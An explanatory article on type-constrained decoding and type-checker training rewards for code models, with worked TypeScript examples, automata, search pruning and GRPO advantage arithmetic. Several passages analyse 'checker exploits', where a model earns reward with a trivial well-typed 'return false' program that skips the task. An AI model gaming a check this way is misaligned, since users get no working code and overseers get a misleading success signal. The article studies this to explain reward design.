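# Type-constrained decoding and type-checker rewards for language models that write code

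## What does a type checker tell you about a program, and where can a code model use it?

A type checker examines a program's source code without running it and reports operations that do not suit the values involved, such as dividing a number by a list or calling a piece of text as if it were a function. Compilers for Java, Rust, TypeScript and many other languages include one.

Language models that write code often make errors of this kind, and researchers have tried two ways of using a type checker to reduce them. In type-constrained decoding, software checks the program while the model is writing it and blocks any continuation that could not end in a program the type checker accepts. With a type-checker reward, the model writes whole programs during training, and those that pass the check earn a higher score. Neither method gives the checker any information about what the program is for,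 so a model can in principle satisfy it without doing the task.

### Types and type errors

A type is a kind of value, and it determines which operations make sense. TypeScript, the language used in the main experiments on type-constrained decoding, is JavaScript with types added. TypeScript's official guide for new programmers gives the example `4 / []`, a number divided by an empty list. JavaScript runs this and prints "Infinity", but TypeScript's checker reports a type error because the programmer has most likely made a mistake. A syntax error is more basic and breaks the grammar of the language, as in `let a = (4`, which lacks a closing bracket.

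A type error warns of a possible problem, but it can be a false alarm. According to the guide, the checker is sometimes overly conservative. Types don't affect how a TypeScript program runs, because the compiler removes them after checking them. By default, the compiler produces runnable JavaScript even from a program with type errors. *The Basics*, a chapter of the official TypeScript handbook, explains that this is because the programmer often knows better than the tool.

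### An unfinished function

Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, illustrate what a type checker can contribute with a function that a model has half written:

```ts
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) &&
    parseInt(num
```

The first line is the signature of a function that takes a string (a piece of text) and returns a boolean (true or false). The function's name suggests that it should check whether the text represents an integer. The second line converts the text to a number and stores it as `num`. The model has then begun a call to `parseInt`, a built-in function that extracts an integer from a string. There are five possible continuations.

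| Continuation | Effect | Syntax check | Type check |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | ends the statement in the middle of a call | rejects | rejects |
| `ber` | turns `num` into `number`, a variable that does not exist | accepts | rejects |
| `()` | calls `num` as a function, though it is a number | accepts | rejects |
| `, 10)` | gives `parseInt` a number where it requires a string | accepts | rejects |
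| `.toString()` | converts `num` to a string first | accepts | accepts |

CodeLlama 34B, an open-weight model from Meta, generated `, 10)` under unconstrained decoding, and the program did not compile. With type-constrained decoding, it generated `.toString()` and completed the function correctly.

The rejected choice was fairly harmless, because `parseInt` converts its first argument to a string anyway, according to MDN, Mozilla's reference for web developers. In plain JavaScript, the two versions would behave the same way.

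Three properties of a program are easy to run together here. A program is syntactically valid if it follows the grammar of the language. It is well-typed if the type checker accepts it. It is functionally correct if it does what the task asks. Suppose the model finishes the last line of `is_int` as `parseInt(num.toString()) === num;`. The result is well-typed and close to right, but it has a bug: JavaScript converts an empty string to zero, as MDN warns in its entry on `isNaN`, so the function counts empty text as an integer. Now compare this version:

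```ts
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  return false;
}
```

It is also well-typed, because the signature's return type is boolean and `false` is a boolean. It doesn't attempt the task, and it gives the right answer for "hello" but the wrong one for "12".

Researchers measure functional correctness by running the program on unit tests, each of which compares the output for one input with the expected output. *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022) translates two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, into 18 other languages, including TypeScript. A function counts as correct only if it passes all of its task's tests, which the model does not see. The usual score is pass@1, the percentage of tasks a model solves with one attempt at each.

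Programs that type-check can still often be wrong. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, on writing TypeScript for the HumanEval tasks without any constraint. About 92% of its programs compiled but only 36% passed all the tests, so more than half of them were well-typed and wrong. For the much larger Qwen2.5 32B, 98% compiled and 82% passed.

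### Why types matter more than syntax

Tools that restrict a model to a language's grammar are older and simpler to build than type-constrained decoding, but they can prevent few of the compilation errors that models make in TypeScript. Mündler and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 2 to 34 billion parameters and found that on average 94% of compilation errors came from failed type checks and 6% from syntax. Qwen2.5 32B made no syntax errors when it wrote HumanEval solutions from scratch.

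That count uses "type error" broadly, to include the undeclared variable in the table above as well as calls with too few arguments and functions that may not return a value. One model, translating from Python, wrote `split()` without arguments, which Python allows but TypeScript does not. Another wrote a function that returned a value only from inside a loop, so it would return nothing for some inputs.

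The 94% does not carry over to every language. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) classified 86,726 compilation and runtime errors in C++, Java, C and Rust code written by seven models. Type mismatches made up 43% of compilation errors in Java and in Rust, but only 20% in C++ and 22% in C. The most common compilation error in C++ was a missing import, at 57%. Part of the difference from the 94% arises because this study counts undeclared variables and non-existent attributes in separate categories. The study also dropped the general category for syntax errors, so its data cannot be used to check the 6% figure for syntax errors. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) found that syntax errors made up around a third of the total, but some models in its experiment answered in the wrong programming language.

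Compilation errors of all kinds also become rarer as models improve, so a type checker has few errors to catch when a strong model works on short tasks. In tests by Mündler and colleagues, 103 of Gemma 2 2B's 636 attempts at HumanEval tasks failed to compile, compared with 15 for the 27-billion-parameter version.

An early experiment by Cassano and colleagues suggests that failing the type check is good evidence that a program is wrong. They took TypeScript programs written by Codex, an OpenAI model, and ran them without checking the types first. If the checker had been rejecting many working programs, pass@1 would have risen. It did not change significantly (p = 0.14), and they concluded that the checker had rejected programs for genuine errors. The experiment did not measure how many ill-typed programs fail when they run, and it leaves room for some false alarms like `parseInt(num, 10)`.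 Passing the type check is only weak evidence that a program is right, judging by the figures for Gemma 2 2B.

The same study found that types in the prompt can also affect performance. Replacing every type in the TypeScript signatures with `any`, which is compatible with everything, lowered Codex's pass@1 by 2.5%. Removing the optional type annotations from Python prompts made no significant difference.

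### How a model writes code and how training changes it

A language model writes a program in tokens, which are short strings of one or more characters from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it takes the prompt and the program so far and assigns every token a probability of coming next. A sampling procedure draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the program. This repeats until the procedure draws a special token that marks the end. The procedure has a setting called temperature. At 0 it always takes the most probable token, and at higher values it takes unlikely tokens more often. The same model can therefore produce a well-typed program on one attempt and an ill-typed one on the next.

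Reinforcement learning changes the probabilities themselves. During training, the model samples programs for a prompt, and a scoring rule gives each program a number, the reward. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that programs with high rewards become more likely and programs with low rewards less likely. The reward doesn't show why a program scored as it did, so whatever tends to raise it becomes more common, whether or not the designer intended it.

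Designers can choose which property to reward. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compares separate rewards for syntax, static checking (checks that do not run the program) and semantics, among others. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends a reward based on running the code wherever tests are available, because a program's correctness depends on its behaviour, but adds that such feedback is often sparse. A type checker is an appealing source of reward because it needs no tests and can check any program. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025) uses the checker's output to supplement a reward for finishing the task, and advises against replacing that reward with it.

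### The two places where a checker can enter

Type-constrained decoding checks each token after it is drawn and before it is accepted. Suppose the model has written `parseInt(num` and draws a token that begins `, 10)`. The constrainer, the software that accepts or rejects tokens, discards this token because no well-typed program starts this way, and the sampling procedure draws another. The model's parameters do not change. The constrainer must determine whether the partial program can still be completed as a well-typed one. An ordinary type checker cannot do this, because it checks finished programs and would reject `parseInt(num` as incomplete.

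With a type-checker reward, the checker runs only during training, after the model has finished a program. Biagiola and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if the program passed the type checker inside their constrainer and 0 if it did not. After training, the model can write programs without a checker. They are more likely to be well-typed than before training, but this is not guaranteed.

### Soundness, completeness and the missing task

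A constrainer can err by letting through invalid programs or by blocking valid ones. Let L_T be the set of all valid programs in the target language, here TypeScript, and L_C the set of programs that the constrainer lets through. The constrainer is sound if L_C ⊆ L_T, meaning that it lets through only valid programs, and complete if L_T ⊆ L_C, meaning that it lets through every valid program. A constrainer that enforces only TypeScript's grammar is complete because it never blocks a valid program, but unsound because it accepts `ber`, `()` and `, 10)` in the example above.

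Mündler and colleagues designed their constrainer to be sound but accepted some incompleteness, so it errs the other way and rejects some valid programs. According to Biagiola and colleagues, it does not support imports, user-defined types, or calls to functions defined later in the file. They tested it on 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B had written without constraint and the TypeScript compiler had accepted, and it rejected 982 of them (23%). Of the programs written under constraint, only 0.69% were invalid, excluding attempts that ran out of time or tokens. Biagiola and colleagues consider a constrainer that is both sound and complete unrealistic in practice for a language with a complex type system.

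In programming language theory, "sound" also describes a type system in which no well-typed program can have a type error when it runs. TypeScript's type system is not sound in this sense. *Type Compatibility*, another official TypeScript page, states that the language permits some operations that the compiler cannot establish as safe in advance. A constrainer can therefore be sound relative to TypeScript and still allow those operations.

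Soundness and completeness don't concern whether a program does its task. The `is_int` that always returns `false` is a valid TypeScript program, so it belongs to L_T, and a complete constrainer must let it through. The type checker can use only the signature, from string to boolean, and many useless functions fit that. Some language features, such as the `any` type, switch off checking locally, but `return false` doesn't need them. A checker exploit is a program that passes the checker without doing the task and that the method favours because it passes. The empty-string bug in the longer `is_int` is an ordinary mistake that type checking cannot detect, not an exploit.

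### Why room for exploits and functional correctness can come apart

For each method, we need to know how easily it lets the model pass the checker without doing the task and how it affects functional correctness. There are reasons to doubt that knowing one would tell us the other.

A constrainer allows `return false` without giving it a bonus, although blocking some tokens makes all the remaining ones somewhat more likely. A reward of 1 for any well-typed program gives `return false` the same score as a correct solution, and such a short program offers few chances to make a type error, so training could push the model towards it. On this reasoning, the reward leaves more room for exploits than constrained decoding does. Constrained decoding might still solve fewer tasks, because an incomplete constrainer can block the correct program that the model was about to write and force it to write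 something worse. The reward might not reduce correctness, and might even improve it, if the model never comes across the exploit in training and simply learns to make fewer type errors.

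## How does type-constrained decoding work?

For every token, type-constrained decoding checks whether the program so far can still be completed into a well-typed one. An unfinished program has infinitely many possible completions, so the constrainer cannot try them all.

### The sampling loop

The component that performs the test goes by the name of completion engine. Let L be the set of valid programs, x the prompt and s the program so far. In the procedure that Mündler and colleagues use, each step runs as follows:

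1. The model takes x and s and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability.
2. The sampler draws a token t.
3. If t is an ordinary token and the completion engine accepts s followed by t, then t joins the program and the next step begins.
4. If t is the end token and s is already a complete, valid program, generation stops.
5. In all other cases the sampler sets the probability of t to zero, rescales the rest so that they add up to one, and goes back to step 2.

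Only step 1 runs the model. A rejected token requires another draw and another call to the engine, which takes much less computation than a pass through a large network. The sampler can't get stuck between steps 2 and 5. Some token must be acceptable, because the program so far has at least one valid ending and the vocabulary includes every common character as its own token.

Many older systems test the whole vocabulary at every step, mask out the invalid tokens and draw once from what remains. A valid token is as likely to be chosen this way as when the decoder samples one token at a time and resamples if the token is invalid, but masking is much slower when the engine that checks tokens is slow. Mündler and colleagues tried masking with their type constraints, and every task exceeded a five-minute limit.

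The engine's question has a compact definition. The prefix language of L is

L^p = {s | there is some s′ such that s followed by s′ is in L},

where s′ may be empty. A completion engine determines whether s is in L^p. An ordinary type checker determines whether s is in L, and its error messages don't help with the other question. Take a program in which `text` is a string. The TypeScript compiler reports the same type error for `const n: number = text` and for `const n: number = text;`, but only the first can be rescued, by adding `.length`. In the second, the semicolon has closed off every way out.

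If the engine is correct, every completed program is in L, by induction. Generation starts from a prefix in L^p, such as the function signature in the prompt. Each accepted token keeps the program in L^p, and the model can emit the end token only once the program is in L.

### Constraints on grammar alone

The simplest choice for L is the set of programs that follow the language's grammar. Programming languages mostly use context-free grammars, whose rules state how to build larger pieces of code from smaller ones. For instance, an expression can be two expressions with a plus sign between them. Efficient methods can determine exactly whether a text is the beginning of something that such a grammar allows. But the rules don't depend on the rest of the program, so they can't require that a name has been declared or that `num` holds a number.

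A grammar can let through text that isn't really code. In *ChopChop*, Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked CodeLlama 7B to refactor short programs in a small functional language, using only a grammar as the constraint. In one attempt, the model wrote "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program" and continued in English. The sentence parsed as a series of function calls, but a rule against undeclared names would have stopped it at the first word. In another experiment, the grammar covered only part of TypeScript and left out `new Array`. Models often wrote `newArray(...)` instead, which calls a function that doesn't exist.

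### Monitors that consult an editor's analysis

When a programmer types a variable followed by a dot, a code editor lists the fields and methods available at that point. A background program called a language server produces the list by analysing the whole project, including incomplete files. *Guiding Language Models of Code with Global Context using Monitors* (Agrawal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) connected language servers to code models and called the method monitor-guided decoding.

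The monitor is usually in a wait state, during which the model samples freely. When the program ends in an expression followed by a dot, the monitor requests the list of valid names from the server and turns it into a mask over the vocabulary. A token stays available if it is the beginning of a listed name, or if it contains a whole listed name followed by a character that ends it, such as an opening bracket. The monitor replaces the score of every other token with a large negative number, which makes its probability practically zero. If the model picks a token that covers only part of a name, the monitor drops the names that no longer fit and removes the matched characters from the rest. Once a name is complete, the monitor returns to the wait state.

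In one example, a Java method uses a class called `ServerNode.Builder`, which is defined in another file. SantaCoder, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and OpenAI's much larger text-davinci-003 both continued the code with `host` and `port`, which are not members of the class. With the monitor, SantaCoder used member names that exist, and its code compiled.

Agrawal and colleagues then ran a larger test with 10,538 prompts, each ending at a dot, from 1,420 methods in 100 Java projects. The table shows the estimated percentage of prompts for which at least one of six attempts compiled.

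| Model | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 52.4 | 65.4 |
| CodeGen 2B | 57.0 | 70.9 |
| CodeGen 6B | 58.6 | 72.3 |
| SantaCoder 1.1B | 60.0 | 73.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 62.7 | 74.3 |

These are relative gains of 18.5% to 24.7%. The smallest model's code compiled more often with the monitor than text-davinci-003's did without it. Some of the benefit probably comes from information rather than enforcement, because the server had access to files that the prompt left out. When the researchers added relevant code from the rest of the project to SantaCoder's prompt, its gain from the monitor fell from 22% to 16–18%.

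This monitor acts only after a dot, so it checks very little of the program and would not prevent the mistake in `parseInt(num, 10)`. Agrawal and colleagues wrote other monitors, including one that checks the number of arguments in a call and one that prevents a program from reading a file after closing it, but tried them on only ten small examples. They also warn that language servers use heuristics to analyse unfinished code, and these can suggest wrong names and miss correct ones.

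### An automaton with no dead ends

To catch `, 10)`, a completion engine must track types throughout the program. Mündler and colleagues first built one for a small typed language with numbers, strings, booleans, functions and if-statements, then extended it to a large part of TypeScript.

Their method uses an automaton, a machine that reads text one character at a time and moves between states by fixed rules. Each state records a position in the program's structure, such as "inside the first argument of a call to `parseInt`", and the relevant types. The automaton can be in several states at once because unfinished code can often be interpreted in more than one way. For example, if a program has declared both `x` and `xy`, an `x` could be the full name or the start of `xy`.

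An ordinary automaton accepts a text if it finishes in one of certain accepting states. Partway through, it may already be in a state from which no accepting state can be reached. A prefix automaton has no such dead ends: from every state it can enter, some further text leads to an accepting state. Mündler and colleagues call this the prefix property, and it makes the engine's test very simple. Let I be the set of starting states and γ(I, s) the set of states the automaton can be in after reading s. Then

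s can be completed if and only if γ(I, s) is not empty.

The engine feeds the new token's characters into the automaton and rejects the token if no states remain. Because the automaton reads characters, the same one works with any model, whatever the model's vocabulary.

The full automaton combines small ones for keywords, names, literals and punctuation, joined as alternatives, sequences and repetitions. Joining them in these ways preserves the prefix property, provided that the second part of a sequence accepts at least one text. Type information comes from the type environment, a list of the names in scope and their types. At the point where `is_int` breaks off, the list contains `text: string` and `num: number`, along with built-in functions such as `parseInt`. The automaton for using a variable accepts only names from this list, so it rejects `ber` at its first letter, since no listed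 name begins with `numb`. The automaton for declaring a variable accepts any name that is not already on the list. When a function or block ends, its local names come off the list.

Inside a function body, the automaton also tracks the declared return type and whether every path has returned a value, and it rejects the closing brace until every path has. This rule fixed the function mentioned earlier that returned a value only from inside a loop. Under the constraint, DeepSeek Coder 33B, the open-weight model that had written it, could not close the function body right after the loop, so it added `return 1;` there.

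### Searching from a number to a string

Expressions are the hard part. For example, in the partial code `parseInt(num`, `parseInt` requires a string, but `num` is a number. The engine checks in two stages whether `num` can be extended into an expression that is a string.

First it finds the derivable types, which are the types the expression could have if the model finished the current piece without adding an operator, a call or a member access. If a program declares `x` as a number and `xy` as a string, the derivable types after `x` are number and string, and the only one after `xy` is string. For `num` in our example, the only derivable type is number.

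The second stage is a type reachability search. Picture a graph in which each type is a point, and an arrow leads from one type to another if some operator, call or member access turns an expression of the first type into one of the second. Adding a number leads from number back to number. The member `toString` leads from number to `() => string`, TypeScript's notation for a function that takes no arguments and returns a string. Calling that function leads to string. The search explores this graph depth first, from the current type T towards the goal type G:

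```text
reachable(T, G):
  if T = G, return true
  if T is marked, return false; otherwise mark T
  for each operator, member or call that can follow type T:
    let S be the resulting type
    if prune(T, G, S), skip this one
    if reachable(S, G), return true
  return false
```

For `parseInt(num`, the search could go like this:

| Current type | Extension tried | Resulting type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
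| number | `+` and a number | number | already marked |
| number | `.valueOf` | `() => number` | pruned |
| number | `.toString` | `() => string` | explored further |
| `() => string` | `()` | string | goal reached |

Because the search succeeds, the automaton keeps the state in which `num` is the start of the argument, and the model may write a dot but not a comma or a closing bracket. Either of those would end the argument while its type is still number, so the token beginning `, 10)` fails at its first character. The engine repeats the search as the expression grows. At `num.toString` the type is `() => string`, so the argument still can't end, but an opening bracket is allowed. At `num.toString()` the type is string, and a comma becomes acceptable. The model could now write `, 10)`, because `parseInt` takes an optional numeric second argument.

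### Why pruning is safe but costs some valid programs

Without pruning, the search might never end. Every value in TypeScript has a `valueOf` method that returns a value of the same type. If `f` has type `() => number`, then `f.valueOf` has type `() => (() => number)`, the type of `f.valueOf.valueOf` is one level deeper, and so on. Keeping track of the types already visited doesn't help, because each one is new.

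The pruning rule uses two properties of a type. Its depth is 0 for a plain type such as number, and one more than the depth of the return type for a function. Its root is the plain type left at the end of the chain of returns, so the root of `() => string` is string. The search also keeps a set R of the roots it has met. It skips a type S if

depth(S) > max(depth(T), depth(G)) and root(S) is in R.

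The search ignores a type that is more complicated than both the current type and the goal, unless that type leads to a plain type the search has not yet reached. In the example, the search ignores `() => number` because its depth is 1, while `number` and `string` both have depth 0, and its root is already in R. `() => string` also has depth 1, but the search follows it because its root is not yet in R.

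When the search returns true, it has found a chain of steps that each obey the typing rules. Mündler and colleagues prove that such a chain can always be written as code, using literals such as `1` or `"a"` for any arguments it needs. Every prefix the engine accepts can therefore be completed into a well-typed program, which makes the method sound. Pruning preserves this because it only removes routes from the search, so it can make the engine reject a valid prefix but not accept an invalid one.

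If the search fails to find any route to a reachable goal type, the decoder can reject valid code, which makes it incomplete. This error occurs only when every route to the goal passes through a pruned type. Mündler and colleagues expect that to be uncommon in ordinary code, though they support this with test results, not a proof.

### The parts of TypeScript left out

Missing language features probably cost far more valid programs than pruning does. The implementation is 11,249 lines of Python, against more than 427,000 lines for the official TypeScript compiler. It handles arrays, the usual loops, anonymous functions, maps and sets, exceptions and many built-in objects, and even type assertions such as `"hello" as any`, which switch off checking for a value. Its unsupported features include:

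- classes and types that the program defines itself;
- enums and generic functions that the program defines itself;
- imports of libraries, apart from one called `crypto`;
- calls to functions that the program defines further down;
- `for..in` loops and destructuring assignments such as `[x, y] = z`.

Some of the engine's strictness is deliberate. It requires type annotations for the parameters and return value of every named function, although TypeScript can often infer the return type. It also requires an annotation in calls to the array method `reduce`, where inference regularly goes wrong. This method combines an array's elements into a single result, and programmers often give it an empty array to start from. TypeScript may then infer that the starting array can never hold any elements. Without the constraint, Gemma 2 9B wrote such a program, and it failed to compile. With the constraint,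 the model had to annotate the parameter and wrote `acc: number[]`, which fixed the error.

It is natural to call a function before defining it, but the constrainer can block such calls. Biagiola and colleagues give an example in which this led Gemma 2 2B to write a program that was well-typed but wrong. Without constraint, the model solved a task about palindromes by calling `isPalindrome` and defining it underneath. The constrainer doesn't allow that call because the name isn't in the type environment yet. Under constraint, the model wrote `is`, completed it to the built-in function `isNaN`, and then defined a helper function called `isN` that the program never calls.

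Supporting this feature would make the constraint much weaker. In full TypeScript, even `parseInt(number` is the beginning of a valid program, because the model could continue with `()` and later define a function called `number` that returns a string. Almost any invented name could be valid for the same reason. A complete engine would have to accept these names without knowing whether the model would later define them. Biagiola and colleagues argue that a constrainer can't enforce such features token by token without going back to revise earlier code, which slows generation.

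### The cost in time

Mündler and colleagues found that type-constrained decoding increased run time by an average of 39.1% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. The median time per task was between about 5 and 12 seconds for all six models. The researchers describe the Python implementation as unoptimised and expect that a faster one is possible.

The overhead is tolerable mainly because the constrainer rarely rejects a token. On HumanEval, it accepted the first token sampled 99.4% of the time with Gemma 2 2B, 99.6% with the 9B model and 99.9% with the 27B model. Even so, at the 2B model's rejection rate of 0.6% per token, about 45% of 100-token programs would contain at least one rejection if rejections were independent. The true share is probably lower, because one rejection can lead to a run of others.

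The method also requires control over how each token is sampled, so outside developers cannot apply it to models available only through an interface that returns finished text. Mündler and colleagues suggest that providers could build it into their own systems, as some have done with constraints that guarantee output in JSON format.

### The guarantee applies only to finished programs

The prefix property ensures that a well-typed ending always exists, but the model may never write it. On one HumanEval task, CodeLlama 34B began to access a member called `sort` on a number. Numbers have no such member, so the constrainer rejected it and the model generated `toString` instead. It then added `slice`, `concat`, `split`, `reverse` and `join`, over and over, in an expression that never ended. Each addition was allowed because the expression could still have been completed. Mündler and colleagues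 stopped generation after 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds, and they attribute the considerable number of compilation errors that remained under constraint to such loops.

Biagiola and colleagues used the same limits and counted how often generation reached them. On HumanEval at temperature 1, constrained attempts with Gemma 2 2B reached the token limit 2.3% of the time and the time limit 7.2% of the time. With Gemma 2 27B, the rates were 0.3% and 2.3%, respectively. Unconstrained attempts with either model almost never reached a limit.

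One cause is that the loop never removes a token it has accepted. Nagy and colleagues describe a program where CodeLlama 7B declared `divisors` with `const`, which fixes a variable's value, and later tried to change it. The declaration was valid when the model wrote it, so a type constraint would have allowed it and blocked only the later assignment. The sensible repair is to change `const` to `let`, but the loop can't go back several lines to do that. They report that models in such situations tend to generate blanks, comments or deeply nested arithmetic.

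### ChopChop and constraints on sets of programs

Mündler and colleagues wrote their automata for one type system, and the automata tightly couple the rules about types with the rules about text. ChopChop, by Nagy and colleagues, separates the two. Its user supplies a grammar and one or more pruners, functions that take a set of programs and remove those that break a rule.

ChopChop's introductory example is to write a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. Suppose the model has produced `1+2`. ChopChop must reject a second `+`, because that would leave the even number 2 as a term. It must allow another `2`, because the sum could become `1+221`. To decide, it constructs the set of all programs that begin with the text so far. This set is infinite, but it has a finite, recursive description, just as "a sum is a number, or a sum plus a number" describes every possible sum. One pruner then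 removes programs that contain even numbers, and another removes those with an odd total. If any programs remain, ChopChop allows the token.

With a different pruner, the same machinery can restrict a model to programs equivalent to a given one, or to well-typed programs in a subset of TypeScript. No pruner of this kind can remove exactly the ill-typed programs, because the set of well-typed ones is too irregular to describe in this form. Nagy and colleagues therefore chose the opposite compromise to Mündler and colleagues, with a pruner that keeps every well-typed program in the subset but also some ill-typed ones. As a result, the model may write a prefix that has no well-typed completion. A full check at the end rejects ill-typed programs, so the unsound prefix test can waste time but doesn't let them into the output.

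Nagy and colleagues also prove that constraining a model with a complete engine never makes a valid program less likely under the common sampling methods that draw from only the most probable tokens. The proof covers only the subset of the language that the engine supports, which was enough for 72 of 809 MBPP tasks. They ran three models on those tasks at five temperatures, for 360 attempts per model, and counted the programs that compiled.

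| Method | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 214 | 308 | 259 |
| Grammar only | 126 | 289 | 236 |
| ChopChop with types | 274 | 339 | 319 |
| Mündler and colleagues' tool | 337 | 351 | 347 |

The tool with the incomplete search did best because it supports more of TypeScript, and the models kept using features that ChopChop doesn't support, despite instructions to avoid them. Grammar constraints did worse than no constraint for the same reason. The range of features a constrainer supports can therefore matter more than whether its search is complete for those features. ChopChop also more than doubled the time per token for CodeLlama 13B on TypeScript, adding between 107 and 173 milliseconds to the about 81 milliseconds the model needs on the same hardware.

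*AGDecode* (2026) extends this approach from types to facts about a program's values. Its constraints let the model divide by a variable only where the variable is known to be nonzero, and follow a reference only where it is known to be non-null.

### A language designed to fit the constrainer

Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025), in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, avoided the problem of unsupported features by choosing the target language themselves. They wanted a model to invent game mechanics while a video game is running, with no programmer to fix errors. Their language, sLua, is a simplified, strictly typed version of the scripting language Lua, and its programs are easy to translate into ordinary Lua.

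Li and colleagues' constrainer works in segments instead of testing each token against the whole program. A parser produces a pattern for the next segment, the model writes text that matches it, and the parser moves on. The pattern must make clear where the segment ends. "One or more digits" doesn't, because the model could keep adding digits and the parser would have no signal to advance. Li and colleagues therefore require that adding to a matching text never produces another match. For an integer, the pattern includes the symbol that comes next, such as a closing bracket or a plus sign.

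A single token can cross these boundaries, for example by containing both the bracket that ends one segment and the brace that begins the next. The constrainer accepts the part that fits and requires the next token to begin with the same characters, a technique called token healing. According to Li and colleagues, monitor-guided decoding lacks this step, so it can accept a long token that starts with a valid name and ends in invalid code.

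The parser is a tree of small parsers, one for each construction that might come next, and each contains the names and types currently in scope. The parser drops branches as the text rules them out. sLua states types before the expressions they apply to, which leaves few possible readings at any time and keeps the tree small. Li and colleagues report that their method can still generate every correct sLua program. With further restrictions on the language and a carefully designed set of game functions, they extend the guarantee beyond types to ensure that scripts finish and do not crash. Whether a script produces the requested game mechanic still depends on the model. They also suggest using the parser as a source of reward in reinforcement learning.

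### Rust and the move from blocking to feedback

Extending full type constraints to other widely used languages has proved difficult. The compiler-related part of Rust's code alone has more than 600,000 lines, and a constrainer would have to reproduce much of its behaviour for unfinished programs. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with the one behind the TypeScript constrainer, describes this as impractical. It notes that existing systems either enforce only syntax or cover a restricted part of a type system, and that an exact test for prefixes is impossible in general for rules this expressive. The paper's partial-program checker for Rust, the first of its kind, does not block tokens.

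The following unfinished function, modelled on an example of theirs, illustrates their reasons:

```rust
fn is_urgent(message: &mut String) -> bool {
  let label = &message[..5];
  message.drain(..5);
  let urgent = label.
```

The second line makes `label` refer to the beginning of the message without copying it, and the third deletes that part of the message. Rust forbids any later use of `label` because the text it refers to has changed. A perfect constrainer would reject the final dot, but it could not reject `label` itself, since those letters might begin another name that the program defines later. The model would then have to generate such a name, even though the right repair is to copy the text in the second line.

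Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues instead complete the unfinished program automatically, adding the missing brackets and filling the gaps with placeholders that fit any type, and then pass the result to the ordinary Rust compiler. If the compiler finds an error, the model receives the message along with its partial program and can rewrite any line. The checker aims never to reject a prefix that has a valid ending, even if it misses some errors, which reverses the priorities of constrained decoding. A false alarm would make the model abandon good code, while a later check or the final compilation can still catch a missed error. The researchers proved that the checker never rejects a valid prefix in a small model of Rust, with a computer checking the proof, and then built a practical version for the real language. Because this version exchanges only text with the model, it also works with commercial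 models that don't reveal their token probabilities.

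## How does a type checker's verdict become a training reward?

In reinforcement learning the type checker examines only finished programs, so an ordinary compiler can serve as the checker. The model writes several programs for each prompt, and a reward function turns each verdict into a number, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Training then favours the programs that scored above average.

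### From a score to a change in the model

Neural networks usually learn from a gradient, which shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the score. A type checker doesn't provide one, because a program either passes or fails and there is nothing in between. However, the model's probability of writing a given program does change smoothly with its parameters. Policy-gradient methods use this fact ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a model that chooses actions). For a prompt x and a sampled program y, the update moves the parameters in the direction

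A(y) × ∇ log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the model's probability of writing y, ∇ stands for the gradient, and A(y) is the advantage, a measure of how much better y scored than expected. A positive advantage raises the program's probability and a negative one lowers it.

The log probability of a program is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, and all the tokens share the program's advantage. If `parseInt(num, 10)` makes a program fail, the update also lowers the probability of the harmless lines above it. Over many samples, these decreases are mostly offset because the harmless lines also appear in passing programs.

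Many earlier studies used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the expected score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without a critic and compares each program with the others for the same prompt. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BoT-GRPO*, give the advantage of program i as

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation + ε),

where r_i is the program's reward and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group.

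### Eight attempts at one task

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the `is_int` function. Five type-check and earn 1, and three do not and earn 0. The mean is 5/8 = 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) ≈ 0.484. The advantages are therefore

- (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 ≈ +0.77 for each program that passes;
- (0 − 0.625) / 0.484 ≈ −1.29 for each program that fails.

Rewards of +1 and −1 would give the same advantages, since subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the original scale.

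Now suppose that two of the five well-typed programs are correct, two have bugs, and one is the version that always returns `false`. All five get an advantage of +0.77, but the reward still favours the trivial program over trying to do the task. Four of the seven real attempts passed the type check, so the average advantage of a real attempt is (4 × 0.77 − 3 × 1.29) / 7 ≈ −0.11, compared with +0.77 for `return false`, which can hardly fail a type check.

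Program length adds to the effect. Yang and colleagues' formula for GRPO's loss averages over each program's tokens, so if a five-token program and a fifty-token program both pass, each token of the shorter one counts ten times as much.

When all eight programs pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A strong model will often produce groups in which every program passes. Qwen2.5 32B's programs compiled 98% of the time on HumanEval, and if that rate applied independently to every attempt, all eight programs would pass in about 85% of groups.

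When all but one of the programs in a group get the same verdict, the exception gets a large advantage. If one program passes and seven fail, the one that passes gets +2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this a bias caused by dividing by the standard deviation. Some researchers leave out the division, but this gives less weight to hard tasks that the model only occasionally solves.

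### CompCoder, an early compilation reward

*Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used a compiler's verdict as a reward well before GRPO existed. Its system, CompCoder, started from CodeGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained further on code. Each program earned +1 if it compiled and −1 if it did not, and PPO updated the model using these rewards. The programs were in Python, which does not check types before running. Instead of a compiler, the researchers used `codeop`, a standard Python module that tests whether text is valid code, so the reward depended on syntax and not types.

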